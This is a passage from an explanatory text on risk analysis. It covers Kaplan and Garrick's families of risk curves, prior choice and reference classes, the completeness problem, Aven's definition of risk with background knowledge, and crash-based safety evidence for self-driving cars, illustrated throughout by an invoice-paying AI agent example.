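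Two risk curves can cross. If one design has more small accidents and the other has more large ones, neither is simply riskier. Kaplan and Garrick therefore think it is a mistake to ask what level of risk is acceptable. They argue that nobody should accept any risk without a benefit, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if another option brings the same benefit with less risk.

### A family of curves

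An analyst who presents a risk curve soon hears the question "How confident are you in the curve?" It sounds confused, since the probabilities in the curve already express confidence. Kaplan and Garrick make sense of it by separating probability from frequency, the distinction that the bent coin illustrated earlier. They imagine operating the plant an enormous number of times and counting how often each scenario occurs. The counts would give a curve of frequencies. Nobody has run this experiment, so the analyst is uncertain which curve it would produce, and she expresses the uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the possible curves. The result is a family of curves:

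$$R = \{(s_i,\; p_i(\varphi_i),\; x_i)\}$$

Here φ is the frequency of a scenario, and *p*(φ) is the probability distribution over its possible values. For any level of damage, the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the value on the curve marked 90%.

Ruth can do this for wrongful payments. If she starts by treating every frequency as equally plausible, then after 1,000 clean tests she is 50% confident that the agent's frequency of them is below 0.0007 and 90% confident that it is below 0.0023. The average of all possible frequencies, weighted by how plausible each now is, is 0.001, which is her probability that the next invoice will lead to a wrongful payment. She can therefore calculate the single number from the family, which also shows how much that number might change as the company learns more.

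It also shows why the Lewis review's complaint about error bars matters for the probability of an accident. The probability of an event on the next trial equals the mean of the frequencies that the analyst considers possible. The *Reactor Safety Study* reported medians, with log-normal distributions around them. If a factor of 5 on either side of the median covers 90% of the probability, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the factor is 20 and the median is unchanged, the mean is more than five times the median, because the very high frequencies pull it up. An assessor who finds only that she was overconfident about the frequency may therefore have to raise her probability of an accident.

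### Must two rational observers agree?

Kaplan and Garrick treat risk as relative to the observer but not as a matter of opinion. They adopt the physicist E. T. Jaynes's claim, from his unpublished notes, that a probability describes a state of knowledge but is still objective, because two rational beings with the same background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. Two observers with identical evidence should therefore draw the same family of curves. Savage allowed them to differ, as the debate over bets showed.

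Kaplan still held this view in 1996. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* he calls a probability of this kind "evidence-based" and argues that Bayes' theorem determines it from the evidence, unaffected by mood or personality. But Bayes' theorem is only a rule for updating an earlier probability, the *prior*, so an assessor still needs a prior to start from.

To test the claim, give Ruth and a colleague, Clara, the same file. It contains the new agent's 1,000 clean test runs and the record of some agents from other suppliers, which paid 100 invoices and got 10 of them wrong. Both women spread their initial probability over the possible frequencies with a *beta distribution*. A prior written Beta(*a*, *b*) has the same effect as *a* wrongful and *b* correct payments in an urn like the one Ruth used before. After *n* further payments, *k* of them wrong, the probability that the next payment is wrong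 is

$$\frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

Ruth thinks the other suppliers' agents are too different to be relevant, so she keeps her Beta(1, 1) prior and her answer of about 0.001. Clara thinks those agents are similar enough to count in full, so she starts with Beta(10, 90) and gets 10/1,100, or about 0.009. Both have read the same file and applied the theorem correctly, yet Clara's answer is about nine times Ruth's. The company's limit is 0.002, so Ruth would approve the agent and Clara would forbid it.

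Jaynes's defenders can reply that Ruth and Clara have different background information, because K includes assumptions and the two assume different things about the other agents. This defense preserves the claim but makes it much weaker. The claim then applies only to people who agree about the data and about the relevance of every piece of it, so it is little help to a company whose experts disagree about relevance. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem on disagreement has a similar gap, since it assumes a shared prior without supplying one.

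Another defence is that reason alone might determine the prior when information is lacking. Statisticians have proposed several rules for this, but they give different priors. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(½, ½) are both common choices for expressing ignorance. With the second, Ruth's probability after the clean tests would be 0.0005, half her earlier figure.

People often expect that enough data will make the starting point irrelevant. For rare failures this is only partly true.

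| Prior | After 1,000 payments, none wrong | After 100,000 payments, none wrong | After 100,000 payments, 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: Beta(1, 1) | 0.0010 | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |
| Clara: Beta(10, 90) | 0.0091 | 0.00010 | 0.0011 |

After a hundred errors, Clara's and Ruth's estimates are almost the same. With no errors, both estimates fall as the record grows, but Clara's always stays about ten times as high as Ruth's, because each numerator is still the one they chose at the start. Reactor engineers were in this position with core melts. They had none on record, so the prior mattered most for the accident they most wanted to understand.

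### Who chooses the similar cases?

Ruth and Clara disagree about a reference class. Kaplan and Garrick face the same problem when they estimate how often a turbine trips, or shuts itself down, at a particular power plant. They propose using general engineering knowledge, the plant's own record, and the records of "similar" plants. The quotation marks are theirs, and they give no rule for deciding which plants count as similar.

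They have a partial remedy, which they call a two-stage use of Bayes' theorem. The analyst first uses the records of many plants to estimate how much plants differ from each other, then uses this spread as the prior for the plant being studied. For the invoice agent, the company would compare the error rates of earlier agents. If they all made errors at nearly the same rate, a new agent probably will too, and their record should count for a lot. If the rates ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, their record should count for little. This would settle part of Ruth and Clara's disagreement, though someone must still decide which agents to include. The weight given to the older invoices affects the answer. If Clara gave each of the 100 older invoices half the weight of a new one, her prior would be Beta(5, 45) and her answer 0.005. At a tenth of the weight, her answer would be almost the same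 as Ruth's.

Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors and about 2,000 of naval experience, though they questioned the relevance of the naval experience. If neither record includes a core melt, adding the naval years makes the melt-free record almost eight times as long. The *Reactor Safety Study* analysed only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump shutdown, which in one of the two reactors analysed cut the calculated probability of a melt after a certain kind of failure by a factor of 10.

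An estimate can also depend on a single case. Regulatory staff estimated how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system fails from 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. That record contained one relevant event, a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany that found the system inoperable. Counting it as a failure gave a rate of one per 659 reactor-years. If monthly tests found a fault after two weeks on average, the system would be out of action about 0.006% of the time, four to five times the study's estimate. If the staff had counted only reactors in the United States, their data would have contained no failures.

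Whoever commissions the assessment tends to make this influential choice, and a company that has already bought the agent would prefer an answer of 0.001 to one of 0.009. Lewis and colleagues regarded peer review as the only reliable check on work this complex, but they found that the study had sometimes ignored or evaded sound criticism. The case for Kaplan and Garrick's method is strongest here because it requires Clara to write down "Beta(10, 90), from 100 invoices paid by other suppliers' agents". Ruth can then challenge that particular choice, though the method can't make the two of them agree.

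### Scenarios nobody has thought of

A set of triplets has another weakness, which Kaplan and Garrick raise through an imaginary critic. A real system can go wrong in endlessly many ways, but any list is finite, so it will leave some scenarios out. Kaplan and Garrick reply that this *completeness problem* affects every option. Coal plants have unlisted scenarios too, so the problem alone is no argument against building reactors. They also propose adding a scenario called "other", which covers everything not on the list, and giving it a probability as with the rest. The evidence, they say, is that nothing in this category has ever happened, and one can apply Bayes' theorem to that evidence.

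The first difficulty is that a clean record proves little. With 300 reactor-years and a uniform prior like Ruth's, the probability of an unlisted accident in the next year is 1 in 302. To claim that it is one in a million, an analyst needs a prior that is already close to that figure. She can base a prior for a turbine on other turbines, but it is hard to see what she could use for accidents that nobody has imagined. The probability also depends on how she divides up the list of scenarios. If Ruth gives separate uniform priors to her three scenarios and to "other", her total probability of a wrongful payment after 1,000 clean tests is about 0.004, compared with 0.001 when she treated all errors as one category.

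A deeper flaw in the evidence is that the count of "other" scenarios is zero by definition. Kaplan and Garrick observe that no such scenario can have occurred, because analysts would have added it to the list. The count would therefore be zero whether surprises were extremely rare or came every year. Because this observation is certain under every hypothesis, it cannot favour any of them, and updating on it with Bayes' theorem does not change the prior. To get real evidence, the analyst has to freeze the list on a given date and count the surprises that come afterwards.

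Lewis and colleagues accepted that no list of accident scenarios could be complete and asked whether the missing ones could double the total risk. In the three years since the study appeared, nobody had found a new accident sequence that important. Some reviewers concluded that unidentified sequences would raise the estimate by a small multiple at most. Others had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty", and the physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone had established.

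The problem persisted after the debate, and *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences* (Garrick, 2018) names incompleteness as the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Much of the incompleteness Garrick describes arises because analysts leave out things they know how to include, such as damaged roads, neighbouring reactors or the steps by which operators recover from an accident, when regulations don't require them. An "other" category doesn't make up for omitting scenarios that people already know about. Garrick suggests that a fuller analysis might catch problems like the one with the valves at Fukushima in 2011, where one reactor lost its cooling. Nobody had fully understood how the valves' safety logic would behave under degraded conditions.

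### How much analysis is worth its cost

A family of curves takes a lot of work, and many decisions don't need one. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguishes six levels, numbered 0 to 5, at which an analyst can treat uncertainty, and discusses when the most demanding is justified. The table applies the levels to the invoice agent and adds when a company could reasonably stop at each.

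| Level | What the analyst produces | For the invoice agent | Enough when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards | It could pay a forged invoice | A cheap fix removes the hazard |
| 1 | The worst case | It empties the company's account | The company could bear even that |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | It misdirects the largest invoice of the past five years | The decision is the same at the bound |
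| 3 | A best estimate | One wrongful payment in 1,000 | Losses are small, frequent and well recorded |
| 4 | One risk curve | The table of three scenarios | Rare large losses matter and little new information is likely |
| 5 | A family of curves | Ruth's curves at 50% and 90% confidence | New information could overturn a decision that is costly to reverse |

The lower levels take less work but can mislead. A worst case has no probability, and an analyst can always think of a worse one. When several analysts each add their own safety margin, nobody can tell how cautious the total is. A best estimate doesn't show the rare large losses, just as the €5 average didn't.

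The step from one curve to a family is the hardest to justify. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazards, gives the example of a coin, where the uncertainty about heads is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand. A sensible person would accept the same bets in both cases, so the distinction makes no difference for a single bet. The review panel also found that the split depends on the analyst's model. One model may treat earthquakes as random across a region, while another treats them as the product of particular faults whose positions nobody knows. The average hazard is about the same in both, but the second model counts far more of the uncertainty as epistemic, which makes the family of curves much wider. A rule based on the 90% curve would then depend on a choice between two equally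 respectable models.

The panel makes an exception for decisions with lasting effects. If the owner of a building expects the estimated hazard to stay the same, she should use today's average. But if new research may raise the estimate above a legal limit, she may have to pay to strengthen the building later, while a lower estimate would save her very little. This gives her a reason to build more strongly now, and she needs to know how far the estimate could move.

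The invoice agent is worth using as long as the probability of a wrongful payment stays below 0.0024. If the company can switch it off at any time, the manager needs only Ruth's probability of 0.001, because she can respond to bad news when it comes. If the manager has to dismiss the accounts staff first, the chance that next year's evidence will move the probability towards Clara's 0.009 should affect her decision today.

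## Background knowledge becomes part of the definition, 1990 to 2018

Even a family of risk curves depends on assumptions that the curves don't show. All of Ruth's curves for the invoice agent are based on the assumption that live invoices will be like the test invoices. If they aren't, the real frequency of wrongful payments could be far above her 90% curve. From 1990, several researchers argued that an assessor who reports only probabilities and losses leaves out part of the risk, and they looked for ways to report K alongside the numbers. One of them, Terje Aven of the University of Stavanger in Norway, encountered the problem in safety studies of offshore oil and gas platforms.

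### Equal numbers from unequal evidence

Suppose the company's old payment software has sent 10,000 wrongful payments out of 10 million, and nobody expects this rate to change. Its probability of a wrongful payment is 0.001, the same as Ruth's figure for the new agent. As with the two dice, new evidence would make the equal figures differ. One wrongful payment in each system's next ten would double the agent's figure under Ruth's urn model but leave the old software's unchanged.

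Bayes' theorem can handle this difference because the urn model specifies how Ruth should learn from each payment, but the theorem does not correct for a wrong model. In the 1970s, for example, there were few signs that diving for the offshore oil industry caused lasting illness. An analyst might reasonably have estimated a 1% probability that a diver would develop health problems within 30 years. Many divers later became seriously ill. Even if the analyst's arithmetic was correct, a diver could not have learned from the 1% figure how little anyone knew about the effects of the work.

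Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (2014), express the problem as an equation, P(A|K₁) = P(A|K₂). The two probabilities can be equal even if K₁ contains reliable models, plenty of relevant data and agreement among experts, while K₂ contains poor models, hardly any data and experts who disagree. An analyst with K₂ has to make stronger assumptions to reach a probability, and readers can't see those assumptions from the probability alone.

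In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (2009), Flage and Aven describe an analyst who needs the probability that leaking gas will ignite in a compressor module on a gas platform. She has little confidence in her crude model of how the gas spreads, but constraints on the study rule out a better one. In their view, her probability is not itself uncertain, because it expresses what she believes given her background knowledge, K. She is uncertain about where the gas will go, and they say she should tell the decision-maker this when she reports the probability.

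The same analyst has to assume how many people will be in the module. Suppose ten people inspect it together and spend a tenth of their time there. The average is one person, but if an explosion happened, either nobody or all ten would be there. If she enters the average as a fixed number, her calculation leaves out the worst accident, an explosion with all ten people present.

### The 2009 definition

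In their 2009 paper *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain*, Aven and the German sociologist Ortwin Renn started from two definitions common in the social sciences. One treats risk as a situation or event in which something people value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. The other treats it as the uncertain consequence itself. Under both, risk is a state of the world that exists regardless of what anyone knows. They accepted the definitions as a sound basis for research but thought they clashed with everyday use. People call risks high or low and compare them, which they can't do with a state of the world. Aven and Renn proposed defining risk as "uncertainty about and severity of the consequences" of an activity, where the consequences affect something that humans value.

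The definition of risk has to include severity as well as uncertainty. The number of road deaths in a large country changes little from year to year, so there is little uncertainty about next year's total. If risk were only uncertainty, driving would count as a low risk even though it kills thousands of people.

The definition does not mention probability. Aven and his colleagues treat probability as a tool for describing uncertainty, and they separate the *concept* of risk from its *description*. A driver faces risk whether or not anyone has calculated a probability. To describe the risk, an assessor has to choose which consequences to look at and how to measure the uncertainty about them, and she has to do so from some K. The Society for Risk Analysis writes one such description as

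$$(C', Q, K)$$

C′ stands for the consequences the assessor chooses to specify. Q is a measure of uncertainty about them, usually a probability, though it can be a range. K is the background knowledge that supports both, together with a judgment of how strong that knowledge is. Kaplan and Garrick's triplets do not include K.

In this form, Ruth would report the number of wrongful payments in 10,000 invoices as her C′ and a probability of 0.001 per invoice as her Q. Under K she would list the 1,000 clean tests, her uniform prior and her assumption that live invoices will be like the test invoices, and note that she has not checked this assumption. Flage and Aven would also ask her for a prediction, about ten wrongful payments, and a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how the result changes when she alters an assumption.

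The background knowledge K can contain false beliefs, because the Society for Risk Analysis requires only that a belief be justified, whereas philosophers usually define knowledge as justified true belief. Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, defends this choice with the example of experts who conclude from data and models that a structure will not withstand a certain load. The experts may be wrong, and because nobody can check in advance, an assessment limited to true beliefs could never start.

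### Grading the knowledge behind a number

The *strength of knowledge* behind a probability resembles what Keynes called weight. In 2009 Flage and Aven offered a checklist for grading it. They called the top grade "minor" uncertainty and the bottom grade "significant" uncertainty. Later papers renamed these strong and weak knowledge.

| | Strong: all of these hold | Weak: at least one of these holds | Behind Ruth's 0.001 |
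|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and models | People understand the phenomena well, and the models predict accurately enough | People understand the phenomena poorly, or the models are missing or predict badly | Ruth can't say what kind of invoice would mislead the agent |
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications | Live invoices will be like test invoices |
| Data | Plentiful and reliable | Missing or unreliable | 1,000 tests, no live payments |
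| Experts | Broad agreement | Disagreement | Clara's figure is nine times as high |

Anything in between counts as moderate. On this checklist Ruth's knowledge is weak, and the knowledge behind the old software's 0.001 is probably strong.

A weak assumption doesn't always matter, so Flage and Aven also grade sensitivity. It is high if a fairly small change in an assumption would alter the decision, and low if only an unrealistically large change would. For example, if the agent could never lose more than €3 on an invoice and saved €12 of staff time on each, the company would gain even if every payment went wrong, so it could ignore Ruth's doubts about the test. Flage and Aven suggest using the two grades to choose which assumptions to study more closely.

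### When an assumption fails

Ruth's assumption about the test invoices deserves that study. Suppose all of the test invoices were clean digital files, and she learns that the company may also receive scanned documents, which the agent often misreads. If live invoices match the test, her probability of a wrongful payment is 0.001. If they don't, she puts it at 0.30. She thinks there is a 5% chance of a mismatch. Her overall probability is each figure weighted by the chance that it applies:

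$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.00095 + 0.015 \approx 0.016$$

The result is 16 times her original figure, and the unlikely mismatch accounts for 94% of it. The expected loss rises from €5 to about €80 per invoice, far more than the €12 the agent saves.

Further testing of the same kind would hardly help. Even if a million tests on clean files reduced the first figure to zero, the overall probability would still be 0.015. They also provide no evidence about the chance of a mismatch, because an agent that handles clean files well will pass them whatever the live invoices look like.

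Ruth can also work backwards, as Flage and Aven recommend, to find how small the chance of a mismatch must be to change the decision. The agent is worth using if the probability of a wrongful payment is below 0.0024, which requires a chance of mismatch below about 0.5%. To meet the company's limit of 0.002, the chance must be below about 0.3%. She doesn't need to defend her 5% very precisely, because even at 1% the overall probability would be 0.004, which is still too high.

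The company can test for a mismatch cheaply by letting the agent process ten live invoices while a clerk checks each payment before it goes out. If there is a mismatch, the agent has only about a 3% chance of getting all ten right, so by Bayes' theorem ten correct payments would cut the chance of a mismatch from 5% to about 0.15%. The overall probability would fall to about 0.0015. This works only if scanned invoices are already arriving in the usual proportion. If the suppliers who send them bill the company only in December, ten correct payments in June are weak evidence that the agent can handle scanned invoices.

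If the company's experts can't agree on the chance of a mismatch, Flage and colleagues suggest reporting the range between the two extreme cases, which here is 0.001 to 0.30. Everyone could accept that range, but because it leaves out the disputed judgment, it is too wide to help anyone decide whether to use the agent.

### Other ways to report the quality of a number

In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation for numbers that scientists pass on to policymakers. They called it NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are familiar from laboratory reports. The assessment is a brief judgment of how far to trust the figure, such as "optimistic", and the pedigree records how people produced it. Ruth's estimate might look like this:

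| Numeral | Unit | Spread | Assessment | Pedigree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | wrongful payments per invoice | 0.00005 to 0.003, with 90% confidence | optimistic | Tests only; no theory of the agent's errors; colleagues disagree |

The spread comes from Ruth's family of curves, so it depends on the assumption that the test resembles live use. Doubt about that assumption can appear only in the last two columns. A pedigree would also have answered a complaint in the Lewis review that readers of the *Reactor Safety Study* often couldn't tell data from opinion. According to Aven, NUSAP uses criteria similar to those for strength of knowledge.

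The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, puts the two kinds of judgment on separate scales. Its likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities. In its 2010 guidance, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" no more than 1%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, depending on the evidence and how far experts agree. On these scales, Ruth's original finding would be that a wrongful payment on the next invoice is exceptionally unlikely, with low confidence.

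Readers could easily misunderstand that sentence, since "exceptionally unlikely" sounds reassuring and "low confidence" partly undercuts the reassurance. IPCC authors seldom have to write such a sentence because, by convention, a finding with a likelihood attached has high or very high confidence unless they state otherwise. This keeps weakly supported numbers from appearing well supported, but often leaves readers without a number where the evidence is poorest.

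In 2002, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined risk in its vocabulary as the combination of the probability of an event and its consequence. It replaced this in 2009 with "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and kept that wording in its 2018 revision of ISO 31000, the risk management standard. A note explains uncertainty as a lack of information about an event, its consequence or its likelihood. This makes missing information part of the definition, but the definition does not require anyone to report or grade the background knowledge K.

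The ISO wording is also hard to interpret. It isn't clear that risk is an *effect* of uncertainty, and people can be in danger without having set any objectives. If the agent sends a small supplier's money to a fraudster, the supplier may go bankrupt. Whether that counts as a risk under the ISO definition depends on whose objectives the assessor considers. The Society for Risk Analysis notes that the definition allows several readings. In one reading, it is a special case of the society's own definitions in which consequences are judged against objectives.

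The society's council approved its glossary in 2015, and a committee updated it in 2018. The glossary separates the concept of risk from its description, as Aven does. Including (C′, Q, K) gave Aven's approach official standing, but it is not independent support because Aven led the eleven-member committee, which also included Renn.

Practice has changed more slowly. Xu, Reniers and Yang (2024) found in *A Multidisciplinary Review into the Evolution of Risk Concepts* that nearly all the risk frameworks that organisations and governments use still combine consequences with probability or uncertainty and pay little attention to context. Aven (2023), in *On the gap between theory and practice in defining and understanding risk*, accepts that many analysts still use definitions that are decades old, but denies that this is because risk science has lost touch with its applications.

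### Does a risk exist if nobody knows about it?

Critics of the 2009 definition object that a risk should exist regardless of what anyone knows about it. The American sociologist Eugene Rosa, who proposed one of the definitions that Aven and Renn set out to revise, held that risk is part of the world.

Aven's reply relies on separating the concept of risk from its description. A wrongful payment is a real event whatever anyone believes, and it is also a fact that nobody knows the future. So the risk exists before anyone assesses it, and only the description depends on K. The new answer to the question about Ruth and Daniel is that they face the same risk but have described it differently.

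The answer uses "uncertainty" in two senses. If the word means only that nobody can foresee the future, the uncertainty exists for everyone but has no degrees, so it can't make one agent riskier than another. Uncertainty that comes in degrees depends on how much somebody knows, which makes the size of the risk relative to an observer again. Aven and Renn rejected the older definitions because nobody could use them to call a risk high or low. Under their definition, an assessor can do this only after describing the risk using a particular K. The 2009 definition therefore doesn't settle whose K the company should use when it applies its limit of 0.002.

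### Who grades the knowledge?

A second objection is that the grades are subjective. *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) describes a case with reasonable assumptions and broad expert agreement, but no data and a model that predicts badly. One assessor could call the uncertainty significant because two conditions for that grade hold, while another could call it moderate because the other two aspects are good. The first reading fits the 2009 wording better, since one bad aspect is enough to make the uncertainty significant. Flage and Aven accepted that the wording was ambiguous, and in 2017 they proposed grading each aspect separately and basing the overall grade on the weakest.

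Goerlandt and Reniers point out that assessors can still disagree about what counts as "much reliable data". They also show that the new rule can penalise extra work. Suppose an analyst has strong data, sound assumptions and experts who agree, but no model. Her knowledge counts as strong. If she then adds a crude model as a cross-check, her overall grade drops to weak, although she knows no less than before.

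The rule also rates knowledge as strong in only one of the 81 possible combinations of four aspects with three grades each. Fifteen are medium and 65 are weak (Goerlandt and Reniers give 16 and 64). Aven and others have proposed moving a risk up a category, from low to medium or from medium to high, whenever the knowledge behind it is medium or weak, which covers 80 of the combinations. Some combinations are far more common than others, so this count doesn't show how often risks would move up in practice. But data on severe accidents are usually scarce, so many assessments of them would miss a strong rating on that aspect alone. The proposal would also put a medium risk with weak knowledge in the same category as a high risk with strong knowledge, although the first may need research and the second may need repairs.

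A British government guide, *Appendix B assessing the quality of evidence and confidence in the risk*, instead uses a majority rule, under which confidence in an assessment is good if the evidence is mostly good. The analyst's crude model alone would then not lower her rating, but the rule could hide the problem with the invoice agent. Confidence would be rated good because the data are reliable, the model is good and the experts agree, even though one doubtful assumption accounts for 94% of the probability of a wrongful payment. A sensitivity analysis can detect this dependence, which a count of good and bad aspects misses.

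Flage and Aven called the checklist a guideline and left the grading to the analyst's judgment. They never claimed that the grades were objective. The probability beside the grade also depends on judgment, as Ruth and Clara's disagreement showed. Readers can dispute the specific reasons for a grade if the analyst writes them down, but they have little to dispute if the analyst writes only "weak". That is a good reason to report the four aspects separately instead of combining them.

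### Doesn't probability already contain K?

Many statisticians would first object that the probability already includes K. On this view, if Ruth doubts that live invoices will match the test, she should adjust her probability to reflect that doubt, as she did when she raised it from 0.001 to 0.016. A separate grade would then add nothing. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley defend the view that "probability is perfect". They accept that people find it hard to state their probabilities precisely, but regard this as a measurement problem.

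Flage and colleagues concede that one can argue a probability is enough when the person who assesses a risk also makes the decision, because she can use everything she knows. But usually an analyst assesses the risk and somebody else decides, for example when politicians rely on a safety study. A manager who receives only the figure 0.016 may know that the company stopped accepting scanned invoices last year, but can't see that most of the figure comes from Ruth's guess about them.

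An assessor also cannot put every doubt into the number. Ruth's 0.016 depends on her 5% and her 0.30, which depend on further assumptions. An analyst who assumes an oil price of $100 a barrel can replace that figure with a probability distribution over prices, but the distribution will depend on an assumption about how far the future will resemble the past. She has to stop at some point, and whatever she still assumes remains in K.

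A defender of probability can answer that Ruth should give the manager her whole model, with every assumption and its probability. But this amounts to reporting K, so the main remaining disagreement is over how the strength of knowledge should affect the decision. The manager can use it to decide what to find out and to judge how far the number might move, and followers of Savage need not object to that. Moving every weakly supported risk up a category is more controversial. If the old software and the agent are both rated 0.001, and the manager rejects the agent only because she knows less about it, she is avoiding ambiguity, like the people who chose bets A and D in Ellsberg's experiment. She then has to answer the objections to the worst-case rule, including that she might pay to avoid free information.

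Moving a risk up a category can also count the same doubt twice. If Ruth has already raised her figure to 0.016 because the test may not match live use, the company shouldn't also move the risk up for that reason. Flage and Aven give no formula for combining a probability with a grade, leaving this to the decision-maker's overall judgment. Two managers given the same 0.001 and the same grade of "weak" may therefore make opposite decisions about the agent, even if they agree on everything in K.

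## Self-driving cars and other machines that decide, 2016 to 2026

Ruth and Daniel estimated how often the invoice agent would pay wrongly, and a manager decided whether to switch it on. Once running, the agent makes its own decisions, as does a driverless car. The car's software chooses whether to brake or drive on, using what the sensors detected a moment earlier, and nobody approves the choice. The people who license or insure the car judge it afterwards from test results and crash records.

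A self-driving car and the people who assess its safety have different background information, and neither has all of the other's. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 3 p.m. Its software estimates the probability that a pedestrian will step out from behind the van at 1 in 100,000, and it slows the car only when that probability is above 1 in 10,000. A safety assessor who knows that a school around the corner closes at 3 might estimate 1 in 1,000. On another street the car could have the better information, because its sensors may detect feet beneath the van, which no crash database records. Dawid's advice to use the more detailed information doesn't determine which estimate to use, since each is based on information that the other leaves out.

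The assessor therefore has to find out how accurate the car's probabilities are and what the car does at a given probability, because the frequency of accidents depends on both. If engineers make the car slow down at lower probabilities, it will hit fewer pedestrians even though its sensors are no better, and its old crash record will no longer describe it.

### 275 million miles without a death

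The most direct way to judge a driverless car from outside is to count its crashes. By 2015 Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles with 11 crashes, none fatal. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles would be enough to judge a car's safety this way. They used the American death rate for 2013 as their benchmark, when crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles.

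Let F be the probability of a death in one mile and R = 1 − F the probability of a mile without one. If F never changes and the miles are independent, the probability of *n* miles without a death is R multiplied by itself *n* times. Kalra and Paddock wanted *n* to be so large that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

$$R^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

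The number of clean trials needed to support a given failure rate is about three divided by that rate. By the same rule, Ruth's 1,000 clean invoices support an error rate of at most about 0.003. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

The 95% here is a confidence level, meaning that a car as deadly as human drivers would fail the test 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safer than human drivers, which depends on a prior. If an assessor starts by treating every death rate as equally plausible, that probability reaches 95% after 275 million miles without a death. If she starts with an exponential distribution whose mean is the human rate, it reaches 95% after about 183 million.

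A car with half the human death rate can easily fail the test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Since no car will be perfect, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its safety if it had some fatal crashes. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. To have an 80% chance of showing that a car 20% safer than human drivers is safer, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. If the car were only 5% safer, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

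These figures assume that the human death rate is known, but it has changed over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. A higher human rate makes the test easier to pass. At 1.4, a fleet would need to drive only about 214 million miles without a death.

In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that nobody had a proven, practical way to establish that self-driving cars were safe before they were widely used. The evidence has to come from use, which exposes other road users to the risk being measured. She recommended starting with small pilot schemes. At the time, manufacturers could sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year under a safety exemption, and Congress was considering raising the cap to 100,000. She suggested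 raising it only after the smaller number had proved safe on the road.

### What the crash records show

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles than comparing death rates. Most of the evidence concerns one company, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and runs driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. It compares Waymo's crash rates with its own benchmarks for human drivers, built from state mileage data and police reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes one that used insurance claims. Waymo has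 published figures up to June 2026.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund.

| Data | Driverless miles | Outcome | Rate compared with human drivers | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports, 2024 paper | 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% lower | |
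| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% lower | |
| Crash reports, 2025 paper | 56.7 million | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% lower | |
| | | Crashes that injure pedestrians | 92% lower | |
| IIHS | about 50 million | Crashes a driver would report to police | 68% lower | 61% to 76% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | over 270 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower | 79% to 85% |
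| | | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% lower | |

The intervals in the table are the crash count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, a formula from *Driving to Safety*. The IIHS researchers counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes, so the range is about 48 to 80. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 per million miles, which would mean about 203 crashes over the same distance. Waymo itself reports a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,026. The intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's count and treat the human rate as exact. The comparisons all follow the same company's cars, so they are not independent confirmations.

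The largest doubt is about what counts as a crash. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, people never report about half of their crashes to the police, whereas until 2025 a self-driving car company had to report even a car that scraped its underside entering a car park. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one, and kept 22%. This step rests on judgment, but to bring Waymo up to the human rate, the researchers would have had to wrongly leave out 139 driverless Waymo crashes in addition to the 64 they counted.

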